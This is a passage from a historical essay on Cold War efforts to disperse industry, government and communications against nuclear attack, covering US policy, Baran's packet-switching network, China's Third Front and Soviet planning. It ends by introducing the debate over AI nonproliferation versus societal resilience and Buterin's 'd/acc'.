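Congress still endorsed dispersal. On 29 June 1956 it added a paragraph to the Defense Production Act encouraging the geographical dispersal of industry, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code. Unlike the highway act, which Eisenhower signed the same day, the paragraph was a statement of policy and provided no money.

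An executive order, Defense Mobilization Order I-19, also remained in force. It made the federal government responsible for applying the national dispersal policy when it located new essential facilities or major expansions. But Ptak found in the transcript of the March 1960 House hearings that discussion of the order included an admission that there was "no active program of dispersion". The same passage described dispersal as a desirable goal that the country could achieve only when industrial and economic factors contributed.

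Under that condition, the government's encouragement added little, because firms would disperse only when it suited their business. Hoegh told the subcommittee that his office was interested in dispersal and was "urging it", but its members were more interested in shelters. Nearly a hundred pages of the published hearings are taken up by a questionnaire on fallout shelters and the replies from states and cities.

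The wording survived much longer than the programme. In April 2026 the U.S. Code still contained the instruction that the government "should encourage the geographic dispersal of industrial facilities". A related provision directs agencies to apply the principle when practicable and consistent with a sound economy, which leaves them about as much room for exceptions as Truman's policy did in 1951.

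Selective dispersal of the armed forces continued. In November, Wakeley's *Dispersal* (1958) briefed Air Force planners on the costs and benefits of spreading the Strategic Air Command's bombers over civil airfields and other bases. The cost exchange was much more favourable than for general dispersal. The runways already existed, so the Air Force could gain a site for the price of fuel, guards and some equipment, and it could move an aircraft in hours. It also did not need to persuade mayors or manufacturers.

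### A last defence of dispersing the cities

At least one defence analyst still thought that cities should disperse. Clark Abt, of the electronics company Raytheon, made the case in *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities* (1963), a study for the Department of Defense. He expected the danger to cities to grow as the two powers put their missiles in submarines and underground silos, because an enemy who could no longer destroy those missiles might aim at cities instead. He also saw no prospect of an effective defence against ballistic missiles in the near future.

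Abt asked how small a town would have to be before it was no longer worth a missile. If a country has P people and the enemy has M missiles, each able to destroy one town, the largest permissible town, S, is

S = (P × f) / M

where f is the share of the population that the country is prepared to lose. With 200 million people, 1,000 missiles and a loss of half the population, no town could have more than 100,000 inhabitants. The country would need 2,000 such towns, which is also what the earlier formula gives when every missile arrives and destroys one site. Against 100 missiles, towns of a million would meet the same standard, and towns of 100,000 would let 95 percent of the population survive. The calculation assumes that everyone has a fallout shelter and that the towns are far enough apart.

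Abt wanted tax incentives to draw new factories and houses into a ring of outer towns while old buildings nearer the centre wore out, rather than moving people out of their homes within a few years. The city centre would keep its offices, theatres and shops. Parks mixed with low-density housing and industry would replace the crowded belt around it. This gradual approach answered the objection that general dispersal would consume the entire national surplus.

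Abt also had a strong argument about fire. In a crowded city, thousands of separate fires can merge into a firestorm that suffocates people in their shelters. Wide strips of open land make this less likely, so a shelter in a dispersed town could be simpler and cheaper than one under a dense city. Abt concluded that moderate dispersal with fallout shelters would save more people per dollar than blast shelters in a concentrated city.

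Abt's cost comparison favours dispersal too much because it assumes an unusually expensive shelter. He had in mind bunkers hundreds of feet under city centres, and suggested that $100 million might build one for 1,000 families. The same sum might disperse the families of 100,000 workers if it were spent on tax relief of $1 million for each of 100 large employers. His shelter would have cost $100,000 a family, whereas Hitch and Capron had priced the conventional kind at a few hundred dollars.

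He also had little reason to expect that $1 million would persuade an employer with 1,000 workers to relocate, since the tax certificates of the 1950s had produced little clear movement.

Abt assumed that people in the outer towns would still travel to the old centre. He thought that reducing the largest concentrations to well under 500,000 people might require a city such as Boston to spread until it merged with Worcester, Providence and other places. Some commuters would then have to travel five times as far, and because they would not accept longer journey times, average speeds would have to rise from 20 miles an hour to 100. He suggested fast trains, helicopters and vertical take-off aircraft. He considered the technology feasible but left transport out of his cost comparison.

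The losses would have fallen unevenly. Abt thought the belt around the centre could be thinned out "without great loss", and his examples included Harlem, downtown Brooklyn, Chelsea and South Boston. Many of the people who lived there were poor, and in Harlem most were black. They would have lost nearby jobs as employers left. Many black residents could not have followed the jobs, because landlords, lenders and sellers shut them out of much of the suburban housing market.

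Abt acknowledged that moderate dispersal alone would be futile against 100-megaton bombs. Even with shelters, he was only tentatively confident that cities could survive a direct attack. His comparison also assumed that arms control would limit the attack to several hundred missiles. His argument depended heavily on that limit, because an enemy free to keep building missiles could again outpace the defender.

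The first US–Soviet agreement to limit missiles, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and did not limit the number of warheads on each. Even with one warhead per missile, Abt's formula would have required towns of no more than about 62,000 people to save half the population. That is close to the limit of 50,000 that Marschak, Klein and Teller had proposed in 1946.

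## Relocation sites, stockpiles and distributed networks, 1950–1965

While plans to spread out American cities were failing, the government was trying to protect what the country would need within hours of an attack, such as leaders, weapons and telephone lines. Officials could move or duplicate these without asking millions of people to change where they lived and worked.

### Getting the government out of Washington

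Hitch and Capron, the RAND economists who rejected general dispersal in 1952, saw a special danger in the capital because the high military command and most senior officials of all three branches of government worked within a few miles of the Lincoln Memorial. They wrote that complete protection was impossible but unnecessary, because restoring authority would be much easier if an attack killed half of these people instead of nearly all of them.

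Dispersal suits a government better than an industry in one respect. A country that loses nine tenths of its steelworks can make only a tenth of its steel, but one surviving headquarters can in principle take over from the others. If each of n headquarters independently has a chance q of being destroyed, the chance of losing them all is qⁿ. If q is 80 percent, a single headquarters has a 20 percent chance of surviving, while the chance that at least one of ten survives is 89 percent. In practice, a surviving headquarters would also have to reach the armed forces and the public, and they would have to accept its orders.

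During the Korean War, the National Security Resources Board sent Congress a bill to put essential agencies outside Washington and permanently move about 25,000 government jobs out of the city. A House committee held closed hearings on bomb damage, but Congress did not pass the bill. In October 1953 the architect Waldron Faulkner went much further, proposing that most existing agencies leave and that libraries and museums take over the centre, as The Japan Times' *Washington isn't working, so why not move it* (2013) recounts.

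Congress paid for headquarters outside central Washington when an agency needed a new building anyway, including roughly $50 million for the CIA at Langley and more than $10 million for the Atomic Energy Commission at Germantown. Most of the government stayed in central Washington.

Emergency offices were less disruptive than a permanent move, because staff could keep working in Washington until war seemed near. In 1951 the armed forces began tunnelling into Raven Rock, a mountain in southern Pennsylvania, to build an alternative to the Pentagon. Civilian agencies got an underground site at Mount Weather in Virginia, about 50 miles west of the capital. Between 1959 and 1962, contractors built a bunker for Congress at the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. It cost about $14 million and had beds for some 1,100 people.

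These sites were useful only with enough warning. In a June 1955 exercise, some 15,000 federal employees moved to 31 relocation sites, but they knew the date in advance. The Greenbrier is about 250 miles from Washington by road. By the time its bunker was ready, a Soviet missile could reach the capital in half an hour, so members of Congress would have had to leave during a crisis, before any launch. The Soviet Union might have taken their departure as a sign that the United States was about to attack. The bunker also depended on secrecy, because it could not have withstood a direct hit.

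### Britain's regional seats of government

British officials planned for the complete loss of their capital. From 1953 they built regional war rooms, which were two-storey blockhouses with concrete walls five to seven feet thick and a staff of about 45 each. The hydrogen bomb soon made these obsolete because they stood too close to large cities. Officials now thought central government might cease to exist, in which case a commissioner of cabinet rank would take complete control of each region, working from a "regional seat of government" with staff from all the main departments.

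In 1956 the Home Office asked for bunkers that could hold 300 people for several months and withstand a near miss. An economic crisis the next year forced it to use existing sites instead. Between 1958 and 1961 it set up the regional seats of government in places such as barracks, a disused radar station and an underground factory that had made aircraft parts. The barracks at Catterick and Preston had no protected accommodation, so their staff would have been little safer than other people in the region.

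Parliament did not know about the network until 1963, when a group called Spies for Peace broke into the seat at Warren Row, west of London, and published a pamphlet about it. The government had spent public money protecting itself while doing little for everyone else, and the discovery caused a scandal. Harold Wilson, who became prime minister in 1964, refused to build the new bunkers the Home Office still wanted.

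### Storing what a war would use

Hitch and Capron wanted the armed forces to store enough finished equipment and supplies to fight for a year or two with little new production. The United States already had a $4 billion programme to stockpile raw materials in case a war cut off imports, but ore would be of little use if bombs had destroyed the smelters and factories.

Hitch and Capron mainly argued that the Soviet Union could make years of spending on dispersal largely useless by switching to other targets or by building more bombs and aircraft. Stored aircraft, fuel and ammunition would keep their value, because the forces could go on fighting whichever industries the enemy had destroyed. They also ranked the Soviet defences that gave them the gravest doubts about American bombing, putting war reserves first and air defences second.

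An enemy could attack the reserve too, so it would have to be underground or dispersed. But depots are much easier to disperse than factories, because they need transport and guards but lose little by being far from suppliers and skilled workers. The country would therefore keep almost all the benefits of clustering its industry.

Hitch and Capron could not estimate the price. They expected the forces to have about $100 billion worth of equipment by 1955, compared with the $250 billion of munitions the country had produced throughout the Second World War. This equipment would start the reserve, and the government would add supplies that fighting used up. Food, ordinary fuel and perhaps clothing needed smaller stocks, because much of their production was already far from the cities.

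Weapons that went out of date quickly were harder to stockpile. Hitch and Capron suggested replacing the oldest part of the stockpile each year, and dispersing or burying the factories that made electronics and combat aircraft. They tentatively thought that a reserve would cost much less than getting the same protection from general dispersal. The reserve would protect the country's ability to fight but not its civilians, for whom they wanted separate stores of food outside the cities.

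The armed forces kept some war reserves, but the raw-material stockpile was what the government expanded on a large scale. By early 1962 it was worth $7.7 billion. President Kennedy complained that this was nearly $3.4 billion more than the country's estimated wartime needs.

### From places to systems

The target-zone maps of the early 1950s showed where factories stood but not how they depended on one another. *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, by Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff in Limn, draws on 1956 House committee hearings to describe how planners began to study these dependencies.

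Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, told the committee that his staff had computer tapes covering about 20,000 factories in target areas, the 400 largest power stations, the main airfields and supply depots, and the population of 25,000 places. They could feed an imaginary attack into a computer and estimate the damage, contamination and casualties. But they could not estimate how much the country would still produce, because finished goods depended on long chains of suppliers and subcontractors.

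Counting damaged buildings could greatly understate the effect on weapons production. Suppose a weapon needs parts from ten plants, none of which has a substitute, and each plant has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving. On average only one plant in ten would be lost, but the chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

Walmer Strope, an analyst at the Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory, gave the committee a simpler example. A dry dock might withstand a blast pressure of 50 pounds per square inch but get its electricity from a power station that could withstand only five. The lower pressure reaches several times as far from an explosion, so the power station would usually fail first and leave the dock useless. Strengthening the dock would not help, but a protected generator might keep it working.

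Strope thought planners could look for such weak links across a whole city, and eventually across the whole country. In 1960 the Stanford Research Institute studied the nation's petroleum pipelines as one network of pipes, pumps, tanks and controls. Its analysts asked how losing one part would affect the rest, and how damage to the pipelines and damage to the electricity supply would affect each other. The National Planning Association built PARM, a computer model that represented the whole economy after a nuclear attack as thousands of linked activities. By 1962 Edward McDermott, who ran the Office of Emergency Planning, was describing his agency's concerns as food, fuel, transport, telecommunications and constitutional government.

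This approach addressed a weakness in earlier plans for selective dispersal, such as Brodie's, which would have moved essential factories but left their suppliers in the cities. Planners did build the models, and a computer study cost very little compared with moving factories. But a study didn't protect anything by itself. If an analyst found that a pipeline depended on one pumping station, someone still had to pay for a second. There was also no way to test a forecast of how an economy would work after a nuclear war.

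### Paul Baran's network

The American telephone system's equipment was spread across the country, but long-distance calls went through too few switching centres. The engineer Paul Baran recalled in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (2002) that computer simulations at RAND showed an attack on American bomber and missile bases would put the long-distance service out of action, even though most telephone equipment would survive. Short-wave radio was not a reliable substitute, because a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disrupt it for hours.

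Baran joined RAND in 1959 and began looking for a communications network that would survive a nuclear attack. He feared that leaders who expected to lose contact with their forces would be tempted to fire first. He told Judy O'Neill in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (1990) that the United States would be even safer if the Soviet Union also had such a network, so he was content to publish almost all of the work.

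Baran (1964) compared three network layouts in *On Distributed Communications*. In a centralised network, every station connects to one central switch, so one bomb on the switch can cut the stations off from each other. A decentralised network, like the telephone system of the time, links several local centres, and losing a few of them can break it up. In a distributed network, each station connects to its neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, so there is no centre to attack.

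To compare networks after an attack, Baran used a strict measure of survival, S:

S = G / N

where N is the original number of stations and G is the number in the largest group of survivors that can still reach one another. Suppose an attack on 100 stations destroys 40 and splits the others into groups of 45, 10 and 5. S is then 45 percent, although 60 percent of the stations are still standing. Baran counted the smaller groups as lost because they could not work with the rest.

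He also needed a measure of how many spare connections a network had. Joining N stations takes at least N − 1 links, so the redundancy level, R, is

R = L / (N − 1)

where L is the actual number of links. Baran's test grid had 18 rows of 18 stations, or 324 in all, which need at least 323 links. A plain square net has 612, so R is about 1.9, or exactly 2 if the net is infinitely large. At R = 3 the grid has about 970 links. Since every link has two ends, the average station then has about six connections.

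Networks with little redundancy split into disconnected parts under light attack. With R at about three, almost every station that survived the bombs could still reach the others. If an attack destroyed 40 percent of the stations, S stayed close to 60 percent, the most that any network could achieve. The 1964 study gives the redundancy needed as both "only three" and "three or four", and Baran's *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965) gives three or four. Extra links beyond that level added little to S.

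Each network held together only until the damage reached a certain level, then deteriorated rapidly. Mathematicians have since calculated these break-points for very large grids. A square grid breaks up when an attacker destroys about 41 percent of its stations at random. Adding one diagonal link across every square raises the redundancy, R, to three and the break-point to 50 percent. Adding a second diagonal raises R to four and the break-point to about 59 percent. Baran's 1965 briefing described such networks as working well after losing perhaps half their stations, which was optimistic for a redundancy of three but reasonable for four.

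An attacker might instead try to cut the network in two. If the cut crosses 32 links, all 32 must fail. When the attacker aims m weapons at each link and each weapon has a chance p of destroying it, the chance of success is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)³²

If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of destroying its link (p = 0.5), nine weapons per link, or 288 in all, give an attacker a 94 percent chance of cutting all 32 links. If p = 0.7, five per link, or 160 in all, give a 93 percent chance. Baran gave the same totals for a chance of more than 90 percent. Even after a successful cut, almost half the original stations could remain in one working group.

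Baran assumed that one weapon would rarely destroy two stations. Hydrogen bombs had made that assumption unsafe for factories and towns, but it was more reasonable for a communications network. A thousand stations spread evenly over the 48 contiguous states would be about 55 miles apart. The stations could be automatic switches, so they did not need a workforce or a city nearby.

Spare links help only if the network can route messages over the ones that still work. Suppose a message must pass through ten stations, each with an 80 percent chance of surviving. A single fixed route has only an 11 percent chance of surviving. Even with three separate fixed routes, the chance that at least one survives is only 29 percent. Baran's simulations also showed heavy losses with routes fixed in advance.

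He therefore proposed dividing messages into blocks of 1,024 bits, each carrying the addresses of its sender and receiver and a count of the stations it had passed through. A station could use the counts on arriving blocks to estimate the shortest way back to each sender. It passed every block on immediately by the best free link, so the network needed no central controller. In one simulation, half the network disappeared at once, and the rest was routing traffic effectively within a second.

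Baran estimated in his 1965 briefing that a network of 400 switching stations could serve 100,000 users for about $60 million a year, around 6 percent of what the armed forces might then have been spending on communications. He warned that the estimate was not conservative, because it assumed cheap equipment that nobody had yet built. In the last volume of *On Distributed Communications* he proposed first spending $23.7 million on development, with several points where the government could review the results and change the plan.

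On these figures, the defender could offset each extra bomber for less than the attacker spent on it. Over ten years the network would cost about $1.5 million per switching station, including links and telephones. If the network could lose 40 percent of its stations and still work, and 70 percent of enemy bombers got through, the defender would need 1.75 more stations for each extra bomber, at a cost of about $2.6 million. If a bomber and its bomb cost $10 million, the attacker would spend almost four times as much as the defender. Cheaper missiles would reduce this advantage, but dispersing steelworks and towns had never given the defender one nearly as large.

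### Why the Air Force did not build it

AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance telephone service, insisted that the design could not work. One of its managers told Baran that even if it did, the company would be "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves". The Air Force was more receptive. RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) formally proposed that the Air Force develop the network, and a review by MITRE, a non-profit research company, also favoured going ahead.

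The Pentagon's lawyers then decided that the job belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, which handled long-distance communications for all the services. Baran thought the agency had almost nobody who understood digital technology. He told O'Neill that he and Frank Eldridge, a former RAND colleague who had become a Pentagon official, agreed in 1966 that the agency should not get the money, because a failure would discredit the idea. Baran gave this account 24 years later, and his opponents might have told it differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* also reports that the Air Force backed the plan and that the agency's responsibility for such systems was the problem.

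The military did build an experimental version of Baran's earlier, simpler plan to send teletype messages between ordinary AM radio stations. It covered the north-eastern United States and reportedly worked well during the 1965 blackout.

### What the internet took from it

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, which the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency opened in 1969. Its main purpose was to let researchers share distant computers, not to survive a nuclear war. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, read Baran's reports and recruited him as an adviser in 1967, but Baran called his role in the ARPANET "very minor". Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had independently arrived at Baran's basic design in 1965, with blocks of the same length. He called the blocks packets, the term still used today.

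The ARPANET and the later internet used packets, digital transmission and routing without a central controller, all of which were in Baran's design. They did not include the encryption he planned for every link as well as every conversation, and the ARPANET's designers did not aim for his level of redundancy. Baran thought a redundancy of 1.5 was more than enough for a network that faced only breakdowns. At the end of 1969 the ARPANET had four links, one more than the three needed to connect its four stations, which gave it a redundancy of 1.33. A failure at the Stanford Research Institute would have cut off the University of Utah.

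## Dispersal by command in China and the Soviet Union, 1964–1980

Truman's officials had to persuade private firms to move, and Wirth had warned that only near-total public control could disperse a country and keep it dispersed. The Chinese and Soviet governments had close to that control. They owned the factories, decided where to build new ones and could assign workers to them. Their experience helps show how much of the American failure came from weak political power and how much from the costs of dispersal itself.

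### Why China moved inland

In April 1964 a General Staff report warned Mao Zedong that most of China's industry was in 14 large coastal cities exposed to air raids or a nuclear strike. According to Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front* (2020), Mao responded by dividing the country into three zones. The first front was the exposed edge, the second lay behind it, and the third was the mountainous interior, where China would build enough heavy industry to keep fighting after losing the coast. Mao also wanted each province to have its own smaller arms base.

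Chinese leaders had reason to fear both superpowers. The United States had fought Chinese troops in Korea and kept air bases nearby. The Soviet Union, an ally until about 1960, had since stationed hundreds of thousands of troops near China's northern border. China did not test a nuclear weapon until October 1964, so at first it could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

Mao's colleagues still hesitated. The Great Leap Forward, an industrial campaign that began in 1958, had led to a famine that killed around 30 million people. The officials drafting the next five-year plan wanted to put food, clothing and the coastal cities first. Their draft gave 70 percent of investment to coastal areas, according to a Chinese economist cited by Naughton in *The Third Front* (1988). Deng Xiaoping and others recommended only surveys and plans for a few projects, as the Made in China Journal reports. They backed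 the full programme in August 1964, when American aircraft bombed North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

Historians disagree about how willingly China's leaders supported the programme. Naughton describes broad support. Meyskens argues that Mao used the foreign danger to overcome resistance, and notes that by January 1965 he had given the five-year plan to a new committee that left out Deng and two other doubters. Either way, nobody in China could block the programme as northern members of Congress had blocked the Rains amendment. Anyone who urged a different policy risked being denounced as a traitor, which made it easier to start the programme but harder to correct its mistakes.

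### Mountains and caves

The siting rule required plants to be "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". Planners also chose sites near existing or planned railways because they were in a hurry. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) reports that some officials took the rule very literally. The team choosing a site for the Second Automobile Works first picked Xiangxi, in Hunan province, then worried that its valleys were not steep enough and settled on Shiyan, in Hubei.

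The rule made some sense against blast, since hills had limited the damage at Nagasaki and a cave protects better than a hill. Construction began mainly in the south-west, when Chinese leaders saw the Americans in Vietnam as the greatest danger, and shifted towards the north-west as the Soviet threat grew.

Most of the programme was new building. The government moved nearly 400 existing enterprises from the coast, with about 145,000 workers, but it mobilised some 15 million people for the Third Front as a whole. Between 1964 and 1980 it invested about 205 billion yuan in the region, or 39 percent of national investment in basic industry and infrastructure. (Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion, probably a misplaced decimal point, since it also describes the programme as costlier than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap combined.)

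The measure applied earlier to the American tax certificates, M = C × (p₁ − p₀), gives a rough estimate of how much investment the policy moved. Total national investment, C, was about 525 billion yuan, and the Third Front region received 39 percent of it, p₁. The share the region would have received without the policy, p₀, was probably between 20 and 30 percent, since the abandoned draft plan gave 20 percent to inland areas and 10 percent to areas in between. On these figures the policy moved about 50 to 100 billion yuan, or 9 to 19 percent of national investment. The draft covered only five years, and its inland areas may not match the Third Front region exactly, but the shift was clearly large.

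Factory records show the same change. Among large and medium-sized plants operating in 1985, the region had 13 percent of those founded before 1964 and 32 percent of those founded between 1964 and 1978. The American programme had no comparable effect on where plants were built.

### What the sites cost

In *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* (2024), the American economist Barry Naughton recalls that in 1982 he came across a complaint in a Chinese article that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front, which would be about half of everything invested. The figure is hard to check because the programme's cost remains a taboo subject in China.

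Naughton writes that many plants produced nothing, while others made tiny batches that workers more or less assembled by hand. Some steelworks were incomplete and made far more iron than steel. In 1985 the works at Jiuquan, in Gansu province, made 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel, and the one at Shuicheng, in Guizhou, made 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 of steel. They presumably had to cool most of their iron and send it to other works to be used. The water at a bearing factory 80 kilometres from the city of Tianshui turned out to be contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water for years.

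At Shiyan, planners spread the automobile works among several mountain valleys, splitting a production process that carmakers normally keep together. The firm, now called Dongfeng, eventually moved its headquarters to the city of Wuhan, but it still builds trucks in Shiyan. Naughton therefore overstates the retreat when he writes that the plant made very few trucks there and that the whole enterprise moved to Wuhan.

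Transport was expensive, and some 2,100 workers died building the railway from Chengdu to Kunming through the south-western mountains. Engineers then had to rebuild parts of it to correct design errors, and the builders of the modern line abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

The loss was greater than the totals for money and workers suggest, because the government sent some of its best engineers and machines to the Third Front. Many people went willingly, and the best workers at the country's main car factory competed for places at Shiyan. But city workers who refused an assignment could lose their right to a job in a state firm. Factories were built before housing, so many workers lived at first in tents or rammed-earth buildings.

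The programme lost momentum in the 1970s as relations with the United States improved, and in the 1980s enterprises began moving out of the mountains. A military electronics complex in Guizhou moved many of its firms to the suburbs of the provincial capital and substantial operations to Shenzhen, a new manufacturing city beside Hong Kong. The state still owned these enterprises and could have kept them where they were, but it let them move because their engineers and equipment were worth more in cities. American firms had also been unwilling to give up this gain from agglomeration.

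Naughton concluded in 1988 that the Third Front almost certainly did more far-reaching damage to China's development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's political campaign of 1966 to 1976.

### How a region can gain while the country loses

The places that received plants did benefit. Fan and Zou compared 73 prefectures, districts of about four million people each, inside the Third Front region. Such comparisons often mislead because governments tend to build where prospects are already good. But the Third Front's planners cared about mountains and railways, and after accounting for these, Fan and Zou found that a prefecture's earlier urbanisation and population density did not predict how much investment it got.

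Their main equation, in simplified form, is

yᵢ = βTᵢ + θ₁ ln(dᵢ) + θ₂sᵢ + other controls

where yᵢ is the percentage of workers in prefecture i with jobs in private manufacturing in 2004, Tᵢ is the percentage who worked in large and medium-sized plants in 1985, dᵢ is the distance to the railways of 1962, and sᵢ is the average slope of the land. The estimate of β was 1.6. If one more worker in every hundred had a job in these plants in 1985, private manufacturing employed 1.6 more in every hundred two decades later. The average was only 2.7, so this is a large effect.

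A second method used the timing of railway building. Planners put plants beside lines that existed or were under construction in 1962, and places that got a railway a few years later received little. Comparing places with similar railway access by 1980 but different access in 1962 gave an estimate of 2.1. The available data on population and industry support the method's assumption that the earlier lines did not run through places with better prospects.

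Private firms in the favoured prefectures were also about 10 percent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 percent higher. The plants had no measurable effect on migration from other prefectures, so the new factory workers were mostly local people leaving farming. In 2004, 5.6 percent of Shiyan's workers were in private manufacturing, compared with 2 percent in Xiangxi, the site that lost the automobile works.

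None of this means that the country gained, because the same money would also have created jobs and skills on the coast. Suppose a plant costing I yields a direct return r and a benefit to surrounding firms s, each as a share of its cost. Moving it from the coast to the interior changes national output by

ΔY = I × [(r_interior + s_interior) − (r_coast + s_coast)]

Suppose a plant worth 100 million yuan would return 10 million a year on the coast and 6 million in the mountains, and neighbouring firms would gain 4 million a year in either place. Building it in the mountains gives that region 10 million a year but leaves the country 4 million worse off, because the coast would have gained 14 million. Comparing mountain districts with one another would show only the region's gain.

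Dispersal could still raise national output if the benefit to neighbouring firms were much greater in poor areas. Fan and Zou found that the benefit was about the same in more and less developed prefectures, while manufacturing in the region was much less productive than elsewhere. In the published version of their study, *Industrialization from scratch* (2021), they conclude that the programme reduced regional inequality but probably lowered the efficiency of the economy as a whole. They inferred the national loss from a model, since they could not observe how the same plants would have performed on the coast. A government might also accept some loss of output to bring jobs to poor districts, particularly when its own rules made it hard for rural people to move to the cities, but it could have done that without putting factories in caves.

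Even the local gains may not last. *Industrial Clusters in the Long Run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2022) examines 150 large plants that China built with Soviet help in the 1950s. Planners chose the sites partly on economic grounds, but they also avoided places exposed to American bombers and favoured those that aircraft from Soviet and North Korean bases could protect. The study uses this protection to separate the effect of the plants from the advantages of their locations. Counties with a plant were twice as productive as similar counties in 1982 but 30 percent less productive by 2010. The plants themselves still did well, but nearby firms had specialised in serving them and innovated little, and entrepreneurs tended to leave.

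That finding is a reason for caution about calling the gains in Fan and Zou's study permanent, though it does not contradict the study, which covers different plants and stops in 2004. The 1950s plants also had a military problem much like the one the hydrogen bomb created for American firms just outside the ten-mile line. Within a few years of the plants' construction, China and the Soviet Union fell out, and the airfields that had protected the plants became a threat to them.

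### What the Soviet Union wrote and what it built

The Soviet Union had moved industry on a huge scale before. In 1941, about 80 percent of its arms production capacity was in the west of the country, and it evacuated more than a third of that eastwards that year and the next. As in Germany, there was time for the move because the war was conventional.

Postwar Soviet doctrine favoured peacetime dispersal. In an article that the CIA (1976) translated, a Soviet marshal advised putting new industrial enterprises away from urban areas and near their raw materials. Civil defence manuals called for developing backward regions and limiting new plants in industrial ones, which was close to what Rains had wanted for the United States.

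American intelligence agencies checked these statements against the locations of the plants. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976), a secret memorandum since declassified, reported no sign that the Soviet Union was dispersing industry for civil defence. Industry had become slightly less concentrated over 10 to 15 years, almost entirely for economic reasons. The memorandum counts the plants that accounted for three quarters of the output or capacity of selected industries. The last column below combines those counts with the growth in output to estimate the increase in these plants' average output.

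| Industry | Plants in 1960 | Plants in 1976 | Change in output, 1960–1975 | Output per plant, 1960 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 25 | 17 | +103% | 3.0 |
| Oil refining | 13 | 17 | +189% | 2.2 |
| Aluminium | 5 | 7 | +197% | 2.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 3 | 5 | +224% | 1.9 |
| Electric power | 106 | 140 | +380% | 3.6 |

An attacker needed fewer bombs to cripple steelmaking in 1976 than in 1960. In the other four industries, the number of plants rose far more slowly than output, so each plant became a more valuable target. The 45 urban areas with more than half a million people still produced about 42 percent of the value of industrial output.

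The ministries that ran industry mostly resisted remote sites, because they would have had to pay for roads, housing and shops as well as a factory. Their managers found it easier to expand an existing works. They also believed in very large plants. The Kama River truck plant, for instance, was being built far from any big city, in a new town with streets at least 85 metres wide. This avoided adding a large factory to an existing target, but the plant was big enough to be a target itself.

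Protective construction met the same resistance. A Soviet publication of 1970 advised strengthening buildings "only if they are economically feasible", a loophole similar to the one in Truman's policy. By the mid-1970s the agencies had evidence of several hundred underground structures at industrial sites, and reports that new plants had to include shelters. They could not confirm most of the underground factories that informants described.

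The Soviet Union did spread some critical production. It had about four tank plants, partly because the plants it had set up in the east during the Second World War stayed there after it rebuilt the one at Kharkov. Heblich and colleagues also cite evidence that planners put special towns for scientific research out of reach of enemy bombers. The United States had also found selective measures like these easiest.

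China's government had enough political power to disperse industry on a scale the United States never approached, so the American government's weaker power explains much of why American factories stayed where they were. The Soviet government had similar power to China's but largely chose to keep its industry concentrated, because its ministries faced the same costs that had deterred American firms. It also probably had less reason than China to accept those costs, because it could threaten nuclear retaliation and China could not in 1964.

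### What an attack would have left

Neither country suffered the attack it had prepared for. Naughton argues that the Third Front never brought China any concrete military benefit, and doubts that small, half-finished machinery plants were a sensible way to prepare for a nuclear war. Dispersal could still have been worthwhile as insurance even though no attack came, so a better measure of its value is how many plants would have survived an attack and kept working.

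The plants appear to have cost more to build than to attack. The programme built about 1,945 enterprises and research institutes at an average of roughly 105 million yuan each, including the railways and power stations that served them. At the official exchange rate of the time, that was about $43 million, more than four times the $10 million assumed earlier for a bomber and its bomb. Secrecy could have helped by making the plants hard to find, but American satellites were photographing China by the early 1960s, and a steelworks is difficult to hide. An attacker might also have been able to stop many plants without hitting them, by cutting the mountain railways they depended on, which had long series of tunnels and bridges.

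Forecasts for the Soviet Union differed more about casualties than about damage to factories. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the dispute. A CIA study of July 1978 estimated that a worst-case attack would kill or injure well over 100 million people, but that a week of evacuation and shelter-building beforehand might cut the toll to a few tens of millions. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the United States could aim its reserve weapons at the evacuated population and kill 70 to 85 million. Each forecast depended on guesses about warning time, the weather, whether people would follow instructions and what the attacker wanted to destroy.

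The CIA thought that Soviet measures could not prevent massive industrial damage. Tests by Boeing engineers, however, suggested that burying or covering machinery, as Soviet manuals advised, could allow early repairs, but the arms control agency called attempts to harden factories above ground futile. The 1976 memorandum estimated that most Soviet industries had only enough supplies to run for a few weeks without new deliveries or state reserves, and the agencies did not know how large those reserves were.

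It is also unclear whether either programme made an attack less likely. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear installations during the 1969 border crisis and decided against it. Many Third Front plants were still unfinished then, and there is little reason to think they affected the decision.

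## The argument over hardening society against AI-enabled harm, 2023–2026

AI-enabled mass harm is large-scale death or disruption caused by people using AI or by AI systems acting on their own. Governments can try to limit it in two broad ways. AI nonproliferation restricts who can build, obtain or use the most capable models. Resilience policies assume that some dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, and prepare society to withstand the damage and recover. Most people in the debate support both, but disagree about which should get most of the money and political effort. The answer depends largely on how long a government can keep a capability from people who would misuse it.

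### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave resilience much of its early publicity with his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought AI required unusual caution. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and called this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration.

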